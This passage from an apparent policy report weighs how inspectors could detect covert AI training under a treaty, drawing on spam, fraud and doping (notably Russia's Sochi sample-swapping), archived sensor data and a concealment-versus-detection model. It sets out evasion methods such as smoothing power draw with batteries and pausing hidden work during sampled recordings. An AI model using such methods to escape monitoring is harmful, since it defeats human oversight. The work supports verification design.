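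The number of messages explains much of this success. Suppose a spammer invents a new kind of message and sends a million copies. If the filter misses the first thousand, learns from users' reports and blocks the rest, it catches 99.9%. The same filter would miss a message that was sent only once. An AI inspectorate can't rely on learning this way if it means missing a thousand covert projects first.

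The average also doesn't show which messages get through. If one spam message in a thousand were carefully written for its recipient, a filter that caught all the crude messages and none of the careful ones would still catch 99.9% of spam. A state running a covert project would take at least as much care as the best spammers.

AI makes it cheap to write careful messages. Much of the research is about phishing, the use of messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive information. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports a test in which AI-written messages were as effective as human ones and nearly 10% of recipients gave away their login details. In another study, researchers used AI to write more than 600 different messages aimed at British members of parliament, for less than a cent each.

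A sender can profit from such messages even if the filter is very good. At a tenth of a cent each, 100,000 personal messages would cost $100. A filter that stops 99.9% would let 100 through, and if 10% of those recipients gave away their passwords, the sender would get ten accounts for $10 each.

Filters that rely on fixed features, such as keywords and the sender's reputation, perform significantly worse on messages that AI has reworded, according to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025). Detectors that learn more general patterns have done better in tests. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* describes one that was trained only on ordinary phishing and harmless mail, but scored 91% on 333 AI-written phishing messages, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Another detector recognised 98.96% of AI-written phishing.

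*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* tested two large language models as filters on 3,300 real messages and 19,800 AI-written variants of them. Both recognised phishing well without special training, but their results depended on whether they also had each message's technical information. This supports the case for checking declarations against records held elsewhere.

### Payment fraud

Banks score a card payment in a fraction of a second by comparing it with the customer's habits and past frauds, and can then approve it, refuse it or ask for confirmation. When banks put chips in cards to stop criminals copying the magnetic strip, many criminals moved to online payments, which required only the card's details. As banks added checks there too, more criminals turned to persuading customers to send the money themselves.

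Neither side has won the contest over card fraud. The Nilson Report, a trade newsletter, has put worldwide losses at roughly 4 to 7 cents per $100 of card spending since 2010. Criminals have changed their methods several times in that period without pushing losses far outside this range.

Losses stay above zero partly because banks choose to accept some fraud. Suppose a $200 payment has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, so approving it costs the bank $4 on average. If refusing a genuine customer costs $5 in complaints and lost business, the bank loses less by approving the payment. An inspectorate can't accept some covert AI projects in this way, because a single one might give a state a lasting lead.

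Generative AI has mainly made it easier to deceive customers, for example by imitating a relative's voice. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 456% increase in reports of AI-enabled scams between May 2023 and April 2024. Growing awareness may account for part of the increase, because victims report AI only when they suspect it. The number of reports also doesn't measure how much money people lost.

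Banks find these scams hard to stop because the real customer approves the payment from their usual phone. Inspectors would have the same difficulty with a customs officer who unknowingly signs for mislabelled servers, because the signature would be genuine and the officer would answer interview questions honestly.

### Doping tests and anonymous surveys

Anti-doping laboratories screen athletes' urine and blood for prohibited substances. Officials divide each urine sample between two bottles. The laboratory tests the A bottle and leaves the B bottle sealed in case the athlete disputes the result.

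Very few doping tests are positive. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA, 2020) reported rates of 1.05% for 2018 and 0.97% for 2019, though WADA's count of a larger set of samples gave 1.42% for 2018. Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report* gives 0.77% for 2022 and 0.80% of 288,865 samples for 2023. These low rates could mean that few athletes dope or that the tests miss most of those who do.

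To find out which, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011 for *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018). The survey let athletes admit to doping without exposing themselves. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell on the 1st to the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete said whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else knew which question a "yes" referred to.

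Researchers can still estimate how many athletes dope. About a third of athletes get the birthday question and half of those say yes, which is about 17% of all athletes. If 46% of all athletes say yes, the other 29% must come from the two-thirds who got the doping question, so about 44% of athletes dope.

Athletes at the same events also took a survey with a different design, which *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) later analysed. Each athlete read four statements about birthdays and one about doping, then reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement is true for about half of athletes, so those who don't dope should report two on average. If 20% dope, the average should rise to 2.2.

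The actual averages were 1.80 and 1.95, which would mean that fewer than zero athletes doped, so some must have reported too low a number. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes had ignored the instructions and picked a low answer, and on that basis calculated much lower rates of doping than the 2018 survey did. They also pointed out that most other surveys of elite athletes give rates between 0 and 25%.

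Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) replied in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that athletes had to keep the tally in their heads and may have lost count. Allowing for this brought the estimates closer to those from 2018. The table shows the estimates alongside the official results from *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

| Event in 2011 | Positive tests | 2018 survey estimate | Petróczi and colleagues | Ulrich and colleagues' reanalysis |
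|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Championships in Athletics | 0.5% | 43.6% | 21.2% | At least 36.7% |
| Pan-Arab Games | 3.6% | 57.1% | 10.6% | At least 39.9% |

A control question gives good reason to doubt the lowest estimates of doping. Petróczi and colleagues estimated that 8.6% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games took vitamins or other supplements, but about 70% of elite athletes usually do. Even the lowest estimates of doping are well above the share of positive tests.

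If each athlete had taken one test, the 2018 survey estimates and those by Petróczi and colleagues would imply that testing caught about 1% to 2% of dopers at the World Championships and 6% to 34% at the Pan-Arab Games. These figures understate how well the tests work, because the surveys asked about a whole year, while many substances leave the body in days or weeks. An athlete who stopped in time could truthfully admit to doping in the survey and still pass the test. Likewise, inspectors can't use a power meter installed in March to find out what the chips did in January.

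Unannounced tests make it harder for athletes to stop doping in time to pass. American athletes in the highest-risk sports must be available for testing one hour a day, according to *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*. That survey found no more doping in those sports than in others, and suggests that concentrating tests on them may have worked. Alternatively, officials may have misjudged which sports were riskiest.

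### The athlete biological passport

Athletes can also avoid a positive test by using a new drug or reinfusing their own stored blood, so testers now look for the effects of doping on the body as well. The athlete biological passport records measurements from one person's blood and urine over several years. Abnormal changes in these measurements can reveal doping even when no laboratory can identify the substance, as the International Testing Agency's *ABP Quick Guide* (2026) explains. WADA introduced the blood part in 2009 and added steroid measurements in 2014 and markers of growth hormone in 2023, according to ONAD Monaco's *le passeport biologique*.

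One of the main blood measures is the OFF-score, which *mRNA Biomarkers in Dried Blood Spots May Improve Detection* defines as the haemoglobin concentration minus 60 times the square root of the percentage of newly made red cells. An athlete with 140 grams of haemoglobin per litre and 1% new cells scores 80. A transfusion raises haemoglobin, and the body responds by making fewer new cells. If haemoglobin rises to 152 grams and new cells fall to 0.49%, the score rises to 110.

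Whether a value of 110 is suspicious depends on the athlete. The software starts with the range found in the general population and adjusts it as the athlete's own results come in. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) calls this method the Bayesian adaptive model.

Suppose athletes' usual scores average 90 with a standard deviation of 12, and each athlete's results vary from test to test with a standard deviation of 8. For an athlete with no test history, 99% of scores without doping would fall between about 53 and 127, so 110 would look normal. After five tests averaging 80, the range would narrow to about 58–103, and 110 would stand out. A panel of experts then considers whether illness or normal variation could explain the result, as *Statistical Discrimination of Urinary Steroid Biomarkers in the Athlete Biological Passport* describes.

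The passport catches some of the doping that other tests miss. Estimates based on it put the prevalence of doping at about 14% on average, far above the share of tests that come back positive. But in one experiment it detected only 63% of people who had given 450 millilitres of blood, and smaller transfusions cause smaller changes for it to detect. Testers can improve their chances by also testing urine for chemicals that leak from plastic blood bags.

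Inspectors could likewise compare a declared data centre's power use, chip traffic and staffing with its history, much as Kimpson's detector compares a chip with its permitted work. Both the passport and the detector miss a violation that was there from the start, because it became part of the normal range.

Testers are experimenting with AI. *Integrating Advanced Metabolomics and Machine Learning for Anti-Doping in Human Athletes* describes a model that used passport data and performances to pick out suspicious female weightlifters. It identified 66.7% of the sanctioned athletes from the 2008 Olympics, 56.3% from 2012 and 25% from 2016. Dopers may have changed their methods, but differences like these could also arise by chance in small groups. *Robust Chemometric Machine Learning Framework for Screening-Stage Triage in Antidoping Urine Analysis* has the more modest aim of sorting screening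 results so that reviewers spend less time on clean samples. Neither tool would help if laboratory officials were working for the dopers.

### How Russian officials defeated the tests

In *The Independent Person 2nd Report*, McLaren (2016) found that Russia's sports ministry, its security service (FSB) and the Moscow anti-doping laboratory worked together between 2011 and 2015 to protect athletes who doped. More than 1,000 athletes took part in the scheme or benefited from it.

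The simplest method was to change the result. When the laboratory found a prohibited substance, it told the ministry, which decided whether to protect the athlete. If the ministry chose to, the laboratory stopped its analysis and reported the sample as negative. McLaren found more than 500 such cases. The tests had detected the substance each time, but the people who reported the results answered to the state whose athletes they were testing.

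The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, knew the tests better than almost anyone. In 2012 his team published a better way to detect steroids long after use. That year he also developed a mixture of steroids that would be detectable only briefly. Before athletes travelled to the London Olympics, the laboratory tested them privately to check that they would pass. No Russian tested positive at those Games, but later retests of stored samples caught at least eleven.

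The cheaters improved the scheme each time WADA changed its methods. In September 2012, WADA unexpectedly asked for 67 samples. Laboratory staff replaced or altered the urine in ten A bottles but couldn't open the sealed B bottles. By February 2013, the FSB had worked out how to remove the caps. Officials tried the method at two competitions in Russia that summer.

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russia swapped athletes' urine samples on a large scale. The athletes it was protecting had supplied clean urine months earlier. At night, staff passed their sample bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, took the B bottles away and brought them back open. Staff then replaced the contents with the athlete's own clean urine.

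From January 2014, WADA required laboratories to upload every athlete's steroid measurements for the biological passport. The passport made the Moscow laboratory's deception more laborious but did not end it. The laboratory falsified the measurements as well, and when it needed to replace stored samples that December, it sometimes mixed urine from more than one athlete to match the expected profile.

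Rodchenkov's account, which The New York Times published in May 2016, did more than any test to expose what happened at Sochi. A television documentary had already reported on doping in Russian athletics in 2014, and WADA had seized more than 3,500 samples from Moscow. But Rodchenkov gave McLaren's team a dossier and described how officials had swapped samples, so investigators knew what to look for.

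They checked the story against physical evidence. All 33 B bottles they examined from athletes on a list of protected competitors had scratches inside the caps. Six of the Sochi samples they examined had more salt than a healthy person's urine can contain, and two had too little. DNA tests found nothing wrong with the protected athletes' samples, because the replacement urine was their own, so an investigator relying on DNA alone would have cleared most of them. But two samples from female ice hockey players contained male DNA.

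Individual penalties took much longer. WADA reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency on strict conditions in 2018, and in 2019 WADA obtained 24 terabytes of the laboratory's data. Someone had tampered with the data, but WADA recovered large amounts that had been "manipulated and/or deleted" (SwimSwam, *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned*). The tampering led to a second finding that the agency was non-compliant, and it remained so in 2026 (Swimming World, *Seven Russian Swimmers Among 300 Sanctioned from WADA Operation LIMS*). By April 2026, the investigation had produced 302 sanctions against 291 athletes (Nair, 2026, *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA*).

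One of the last cases concerned four rowers whose samples from 2014 contained the same three steroids as the Sochi mixture. The International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* reports that the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled in April 2026, almost twelve years after the offences. The court banned three of the rowers for two years and three months, but counted from April 2021, so the bans had already ended. It could still strike out old race results, but an AI treaty has no equivalent remedy for a model that a state has been using for twelve years.

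### Which contest an AI treaty most resembles

The table compares the four contests with an AI treaty.

| | Malware | Spam | Payment fraud | Doping | AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | Many new files every day | Billions of messages a day | Billions of payments a week | 288,865 samples in 2023 | Perhaps a few serious attempts |
| Feedback to the defender | Often late | Fast, from users | Fairly fast, from customers | Little unless a test or insider exposes someone | Almost none |
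| Feedback to the evader | Fast | Fast | Immediate | Some, from private tests | Slow without a copy of the detector |
| Cost of a miss | Trivial to very high | Usually trivial | Usually modest | An unfair result | Possibly a decisive lead |
| Cost of a false alarm | A blocked program | A lost message | A refused payment | A damaged career | A diplomatic crisis |
| Testing against the detector | Easy, on public scanners | Easy, with a mail account | Possible, with small payments | Easy for a state with a laboratory | Depends on what the treaty reveals |
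| State backing | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Almost always |

Of these four cases, state-run doping is the closest match to cheating on an AI agreement. Russia's government organised the cheating, controlled the building where the tests took place and could discipline anyone who talked. It adapted to new rules within months. Inspectors at a declared data centre would depend on the host government in much the same way if government employees installed the sensors or handled the readings. Russia's scheme therefore strengthens the case for sensors that inspectors own, for sending copies of data abroad at once and for protecting informants.

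Some differences between doping and AI development help AI inspectors. Traces of a drug can leave the body in days, but a state can't dismantle a large data centre before a visit without anyone noticing. WADA had no satellites or spies, while the states that signed an AI treaty would have both and a strong reason to use them. But a covert AI project might have to escape detection for only a few months, whereas Russia's officials had to protect hundreds of athletes through repeated competitions, and each new sample gave investigators another chance.

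Malware is a better guide to one part of the problem, recognising disguised training from meter readings, because in both cases the evader can try many versions. Rahman and Tajdari's rounds of disguise and retraining look like a short version of the contest between malware writers and detectors. If their detectors lost accuracy over time as malware detectors do, inspectors would have to keep inventing disguises themselves and retraining the detectors on them for as long as the agreement lasted.

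Spam filtering is the least useful comparison, even though it has the most impressive detection rate. A mail provider learns from billions of messages, owns the filter, and can change it within hours without the spammers' consent. An AI inspectorate might need every party's consent to update software inside their data centres, and a cheating state would have reason to delay. A provider can also move a doubtful message to a spam folder, where the recipient can retrieve it. Inspectors have no equally harmless way to act on a doubtful alarm about a rival state.

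### Cheating that nobody finds

The accuracy of a detection rate depends on how well the misses are counted. People notice spam in their inboxes, and cardholders notice payments they didn't make, so providers and banks have a fair idea of how much they fail to stop. There is no similar signal when a doper passes every test. Until investigators uncovered Russia's doping scheme, the official figures included its false negatives as clean samples, which made the sport look cleaner than it was.

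A successful covert AI project would also go unnoticed, so inspectors could not work out their true detection rate from their own files. If they discover nine violations and a tenth comes to light later by accident, their detection rate appears to be 90%. If another 20 never come to light, the true rate is 30%.

Inspectors could estimate how many violations they have missed by comparing two independent sources. If sensors expose ten violations, informants expose eight, and four appear on both lists, the sensors caught half of the violations the informants found. That suggests about 20 violations in total, six of which neither source found. But careless cheaters are probably easier for both sources to catch, which would make the estimate too low. The method also needs more known violations than an AI treaty is likely to produce.

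An anonymous survey would have trouble for a similar reason. If inspectors asked 2,000 data-centre employees about undeclared work, as the 2018 survey asked athletes about doping, the result would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to measure doping at 20% or 40%, but not to tell whether one employee in a thousand knew about a covert project or none did.

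## Re-examining stored monitoring data with later detectors

In retrospective reanalysis, inspectors can test stored data or samples again years later with better detection methods. The cheater had to choose a disguise before the violation began, knowing only the methods of the time, and can no longer improve it.

In a small example from Gargiulo and Kulp's work on chip current, the rule they added for their hardest disguise detected training in recordings where their first detector had missed it. An operator who had used that disguise in a real data centre could not have changed what the probes had already recorded.

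### Olympic samples kept for ten years

The best evidence comes from sport. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored all doping samples from the Summer Games since 2004, as Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues explain in *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results*. It could initially retest them for up to eight years. According to the IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*, the limit rose to ten years after the 2016 Games in Rio.

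The main round of retests began shortly before those Games. The IOC (2017) published the results for Beijing, and the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) gives those for London. The numbers of positive tests at the time come from Wassong's history of Olympic anti-doping policy, *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* (2026).

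| Games | Original tests | Positive at the time | Samples retested | Violations found by retests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 6 | 1,053 | 65 |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 7 | 2,727 | 73 |

The retests found about ten times as many violations as the original tests, from far fewer samples. Officials picked the samples most likely to be positive, so the results don't show how common doping was. The first 584 London samples that the IOC selected produced at least 44 violations (7.5%), while the other 2,143 produced at most 29 (1.4%).

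Most of the London cases depended on a new test for steroids. The body breaks a steroid down into chemicals called metabolites, which laboratories look for in urine. Some disappear within days and others remain for weeks. In 2011, Rodchenkov, the Moscow laboratory's director, and a colleague discovered six new metabolites of the steroid turinabol. The Associated Press' *Russia's lab wizard created drug cocktails but caught cheats* (2016) reports the two chemists' estimate that one of these extended the detection period from a few days to as much as seven weeks.

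In *Long-term detection of dehydrochloromethyltestosterone*, Sobolevsky and Rodchenkov report that their laboratory found turinabol in 25 samples in 2011, the first year it used the new marker. An older marker would have revealed it in only four of them. They published the discovery too late for the London tests, but the athletes' urine was still in storage.

Kolliari-Turner and colleagues found that doping cases affected 134 medal-winning performances between 1968 and 2012. Officials identified only 26% of these cases during the Games. Retests identified 57%, and the announcements came an average of 6.8 years after the Games.

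Retests of the Rio samples have found much less. The International Testing Agency (2026) had counted ten positive samples by January and reported another in March. One likely reason is that the Rio laboratory already had the steroid test that caught most of the London dopers, as Dopinglist's *Re-analysis program for the Olympic Games Rio 2016 is launched* notes. An archive is most useful when the original test was weak and a later one is much better.

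### Air records, satellite images and seismic archives

Stored records have also exposed violations of an environmental treaty. CFC-11, a gas once common in foams and refrigeration, damages the ozone layer, and countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing it by 2010. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions were rising again. The paper's abstract, reposted by the blog Desdemona Despair, puts the increase at about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, give or take 5,000. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

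Researchers located much of the source using records from two air-monitoring stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Plumes of pollution had caused spikes of CFC-11 in the measurements, and the spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The researchers then used weather data to simulate where the plumes had come from, as they describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Nature Asia reports that most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The result was published in 2019, about six years after the increase began.

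The measurements from 2008–2012 mattered more here than any new instrument, because without them nobody could have shown that the later emissions were unusual. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019, so exposure may have helped end the violation. But eastern China accounted for only about 40% to 60% of the global rise. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded no increase that could explain the rest, some of which may have come from regions with no station nearby.

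Satellite archives can hold evidence for years before anyone recognises it. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that international inspectors later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Once the location was public, a satellite company found the building in an image from September 2003, with construction well under way. Analysts had needed a reason to look there, not a better detector. AI that can search a whole archive for one type of building would make inspectors less dependent on being told where to look.

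Better detection methods find weaker signals in stored data, but these are often harder to interpret. The seismologists Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen searched old seismic recordings for faint signals resembling those of a known North Korean nuclear test, and in 2015 they reported a possible small test on May 12, 2010. Another team re-examined the event in 2017 and concluded that it looked more like an earthquake.

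### How detection builds up over time

Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting a violation at once and, if they miss it, a 20% chance each year of finding it in the stored data. The chance that it is still hidden after n years is 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that inspectors have found it by then is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes that 30% of violations leave no trace in the archive.

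| Years after the violation | Every violation leaves a trace | 30% leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% |
| 2 | 55% | 44% |
| 5 | 77% | 57% |
| 10 | 92% | 66% |

The last column can never exceed 70%, however long the inspectors wait. The first column is probably too optimistic as well, because a disguise that has survived several new detection methods is likely to be a good one, so the yearly chance of seeing through it would fall over time.

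On the other hand, AI might help inspectors develop new detectors much faster than sports chemists develop new tests. If the 20% chance applied every month instead of every year, the chance of detection would reach 64% after three months and 95% after a year. Faster research would reduce the main weakness of an archive, late detection.

### Whether late detection deters

Late exposure can deter a state that has a lot to lose from it. Suppose a covert training run takes three months and is worth 100 units to the state, which would lose 200 if caught during the run. With a 30% chance of being caught and no archive, the state expects to gain 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 units by cheating. Based on the first column of the table, an archive adds a 62% chance of exposure over the next ten years. If the state gives a late penalty half the weight of a prompt one, the archive lowers its expected result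 by 62 units to −52, so it no longer expects to gain by cheating.

Now suppose the covert system is worth 1,000 units because it gives the state a decisive advantage and leaves rivals too weak to punish it later. The state then expects 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 200 = 640 units with or without an archive, so only detection during the run could change its decision.

The half weight has some support from sport. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime*, a study of German cyclists and track and field athletes, reports that athletes see retests as having half the deterrent effect of being caught soon after giving a sample. Athletes had known since 2004 that the IOC was storing samples, and in 2009 retests exposed two medallists from the 2008 Beijing Games. This did not deter everyone, as retests later caught 28 medallists from the 2012 London Games.

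Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues (2025) simulated athletes' decisions in *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*. They varied the number of stored samples from two to ten per competition and the storage time from two to eight periods. By their formula, raising both from the lowest to the highest value would increase the share of athletes caught from about 0.4% to 2.2%, but reduce the share who doped by only about 1.5 percentage points. Longer storage makes punishment more likely but also delays it, and athletes near the end of a career have less to fear from a ban. Later detection may likewise do less to deter a leader who expects to leave office soon.

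### What an AI agreement could store

No one appears to have published a proposal for an archive of AI records intended mainly for detectors that don't exist yet. Shavit's scheme comes closest, because operators would keep a history of each training run for inspectors to check later. Research on forged training histories suggests re-checking old records with newer detectors could work. A history forged to pass the checks proposed in 2021 would now also have to pass the test that Choi and colleagues published in 2023.

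Power readings are another obvious choice to store, but the amount of data varies enormously with the sampling rate. The table shows the storage needed for a year of readings at a site with 100,000 chips, assuming two bytes per reading and no compression. The sampling rates come from the experiments on telemetry, current probes and power meters.

| Record | Readings per second | Storage per year |
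|---|---|---|
| One power meter for the site | 2 | 126 megabytes |
| Telemetry | 9 per chip | 57 terabytes |
| Current probes at reduced speed | 38,000 per chip | 240 petabytes |
| Current probes at full speed | 10 million per chip | 63 exabytes |

The meter readings would fit on a phone, but 63 exabytes of fast readings would need a huge dedicated storage centre. A sensible compromise would be to keep all the slow readings and a random sample of the fast ones. Recording each chip at full speed for five seconds a day would take about 3.7 petabytes a year, and a three-month run would leave about 90 recordings of each chip. It must be impossible to detect from the chips when a recording is due, or an operator could pause the hidden work for those five seconds.

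Inspectors could also keep network logs that record how much data moved between which machines, but not the contents. Later software might find traffic patterns suggesting that several sites had trained one model together. Chip sales records and serial numbers take up little space, so inspectors could keep them for years. If a smuggling case came to light in year six, they could check what the same buyers had done in year one. Satellite operators already keep old images, which Epoch AI used to date the construction of the Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

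Operators could also deposit a cryptographic hash of each finished model. If a powerful model appeared later, inspectors could ask for its weights and check whether their hash matched one deposited on the claimed date. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the operator would also have to keep the original model and show how any modified version came from it.

Inspectors can search a digital record, such as a power trace, as often as they like without using it up, which is an advantage over urine samples. The IOC has only a limited amount of each urine sample, so it tries to wait for new tests and often leaves retesting until close to the deadline. Inspectors with digital records have no such reason to wait.

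### Who keeps the archive

An archive is of little use to inspectors if the cheater controls it. In a sworn statement, Rodchenkov (2017) said that Russia held stored samples, laboratory records, backup data and other evidence that would confirm his account of doping at the Sochi Games. The World Anti-Doping Agency obtained the Moscow laboratory's records only in 2019, after someone had altered them.

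The safest option is to copy the data abroad as soon as a sensor records it. States may refuse, because detailed readings could reveal how their best models work. Encryption only partly solves this, because a rival that holds the encrypted files for ten years has that long to break the encryption or steal the key, and can then analyse the data with the methods available by then. Lawful developers, like cheaters, can't know what someone may later learn from a record they hand over today.

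As a compromise, the host country could keep the data and send only hashes abroad. The host could then destroy files but couldn't alter them unnoticed, and the agreement could treat a missing file as a violation in itself. Inspectors would run new detectors on the data in a sealed room, like the one proposed for AI analysts, and take away only the result. The host could still destroy files and blame a fire, so the two sides might keep a second copy in a third country under two locks, with each side holding one key.

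A fixed limit on how long records are stored protects lawful secrets, but it also lets cheaters know when those records can no longer expose them. The IOC's Beijing programme closed after eight years, regardless of what tests chemists might invent later. An AI agreement could require deleting most records after ten years and keeping a random tenth for longer, so that no operator would know which violations were safe from detection. Secrets about AI models probably lose much of their value within a decade, which should make long storage easier to accept.

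Inspectors would also need to decide in advance who may order a new search and what they must disclose about it. The IOC does not publish its detailed plans for retests because doing so would help cheaters. A state that suspects harassment may want advance notice of every search, but inspectors can safely give notice only after they have the hashes of all the relevant files.

### False alarms from repeated searches

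Each new search of stored data can lead to more false accusations. Suppose inspectors re-examine the records of 4,998 lawful sites once a year for ten years, each time with a new method that has a 1% false-alarm rate. If the methods' errors are unrelated, about 478 of those sites would trigger at least one false alarm. To keep the number near 50, each search would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and inspectors would miss more real violations at that stricter threshold.

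Inspectors can reduce this problem by developing a new method on one half of the archive and testing it on the other, where a chance pattern from the first half usually won't appear. They can also require support from a different kind of record, such as network logs, before making an accusation.

Another difficulty is that more sensitive tests also pick up traces with innocent causes. Sports laboratories can now detect amounts of a drug so small that they may have come from contaminated supplements or intimate contact with someone who took it, according to *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine*. Thevis (2024) still recommends retesting stored samples when methods improve, but warns that laboratories must distinguish accidental exposure from doping. In an AI archive, a more sensitive detector might pick up a student's small training experiment or a few minutes of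 equipment testing.

The accused may also dispute the new method. Three athletes challenged the reliability of the turinabol test at the Court of Arbitration for Sport, according to Doping.nl's *CAS 2016_A_4803 Ekaterina Gnidenko vs IOC & UCI*. Some laboratory directors privately doubted the original research because it came from the Moscow laboratory, but they told the Associated Press that work elsewhere had confirmed it. Appeals can also overturn many findings. Wassong reports that officials charged 43 athletes after re-examining samples from the Sochi Games, and that most of those athletes appealed successfully.

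Lawful operators would find alarms about old data especially hard to answer. The engineer who could explain an odd power pattern from eight years ago may have left, and the software may no longer run. An agreement should therefore require operators to keep job records for as long as inspectors keep sensor data. It could also allow inspectors to ask questions and make further checks after an alarm from a new method, but reserve penalties for cases with independent evidence.

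### Disguises designed to last

Later methods cannot recover details that the sensor never recorded. For example, a power meter that averages its readings over a second loses most of the regular rise and fall in power draw during training, and better software could recover little of that pattern from an archive of those averages. An operator could also use batteries to smooth the power draw before the meter measured it. An undeclared site would have no meter, so inspectors would have only satellite images, trade records and whatever intelligence agencies had collected.

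A careful cheater will try to keep information out of the archive, not just fool today's detector. Inspectors should therefore record more than their current software needs, as far as secrecy and cost allow. Similarly, the IOC has funded storage of samples that other organisations take in the months before the Games, when athletes may be doping in training.

Rodchenkov's conduct shows that cheaters can anticipate better tests. McLaren's investigation found that Rodchenkov had warned that retests would probably expose turinabol, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*. He replaced it with trenbolone in the mixture he developed for Russian athletes. The Associated Press reported in December 2016 that more than 100 IOC retest cases had included no positives for trenbolone, because nobody had found a long-lasting metabolite of it. The retests mostly caught athletes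 who had used drugs that Rodchenkov had already abandoned.

AI could give more cheaters that kind of foresight. A state could have AI agents develop stronger detectors than the inspectors have, then choose a disguise that defeats all of them. This would be expensive, and the state would still have to guess which detection methods its rivals might invent over the next ten years. It could rule out more of those methods if it knew exactly what the inspectors were storing, and under a treaty it probably would, at least for the sensors in its own data centres. Satellite images and foreign sales records are harder to plan around, because the state can't be sure what its rivals have kept.

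## A numerical model of concealment racing detection

Because concealment and detection both keep improving, inspectors who are ahead today could be behind in ten years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model this race between hiding nuclear weapons programmes and detecting them.

In their model, a state hiding a programme benefits from AI that supplies expertise it would otherwise have to recruit, from 3D printing that lets it use smaller workshops, and from simulations that replace visible tests. Inspectors benefit from better satellites, sensors and software for searching trade data. Allison and Herzog give each side a score in abstract points, P(t) for concealment and D(t) for detection in year t, and subtract one from the other to get the Relative Advantage Index:

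RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Concealment leads when the index is positive, and detection leads when it is negative.

### The equations and starting values

Concealment follows an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off as it nears a ceiling:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g depends on how fast AI improves. The constant 5 makes the curve start at 20, since 120/(1 + 5) = 20. Detection starts at 50 and changes only when inspectors install an upgrade.

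The index then determines the detection probability for an attempt made in year t:

detection probability = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.1 is a floor on the detection probability, because there is always some chance that a secret programme will come to light. The probability is 55% if the two sides are level, about 89% if detection leads by five points, and 21% if concealment leads by five. Equation 2 in the paper is an earlier version without the floor. It reverses the sign of the index, so detection would become more likely as concealment improved. Equation 5 corrects this.

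R(10) is the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. Allison and Herzog calculate it by multiplying the yearly rate of attempts by the chance that inspectors miss one, then adding up the results over the decade. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R(10)).

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment at the start | 20 | Judgement that detection now has a clear lead |
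| Detection at the start | 50 | Same judgement |
| Ceiling on concealment | 120 | Assumed limits of materials and physics |
| Lowest detection probability | 10% | Assumption |
| Attempts per year | 0.05 | Ten capable states, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of trying |
| Detector upgrades | +5 in year 3, +4 in year 7 | Comparison with past advances, such as routine satellite imagery |

### The slow-AI case by hand

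In the slowest case, g is 0.23, so concealment would double about every three years if there were no ceiling. Detection rises to 55 in year 3. Concealment overtakes it when

120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

This means 1 + 5e^(−0.23t) is 2.18, so e^(−0.23t) is 0.236. Taking logarithms gives 0.23t = 1.44, and t is about 6.3 years. The upgrade in year 7 raises detection to 59, but concealment has just reached 60.

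Concealment therefore leads for the last 3.7 years of the decade. As its lead grows, the chance of missing an attempt soon approaches 90%. Multiplying 0.05 attempts a year by 0.9 and by 3.73 years gives 0.168 expected undetected attempts, close to the 0.17 from the full calculation. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is about 16%.

### Six results from one rule

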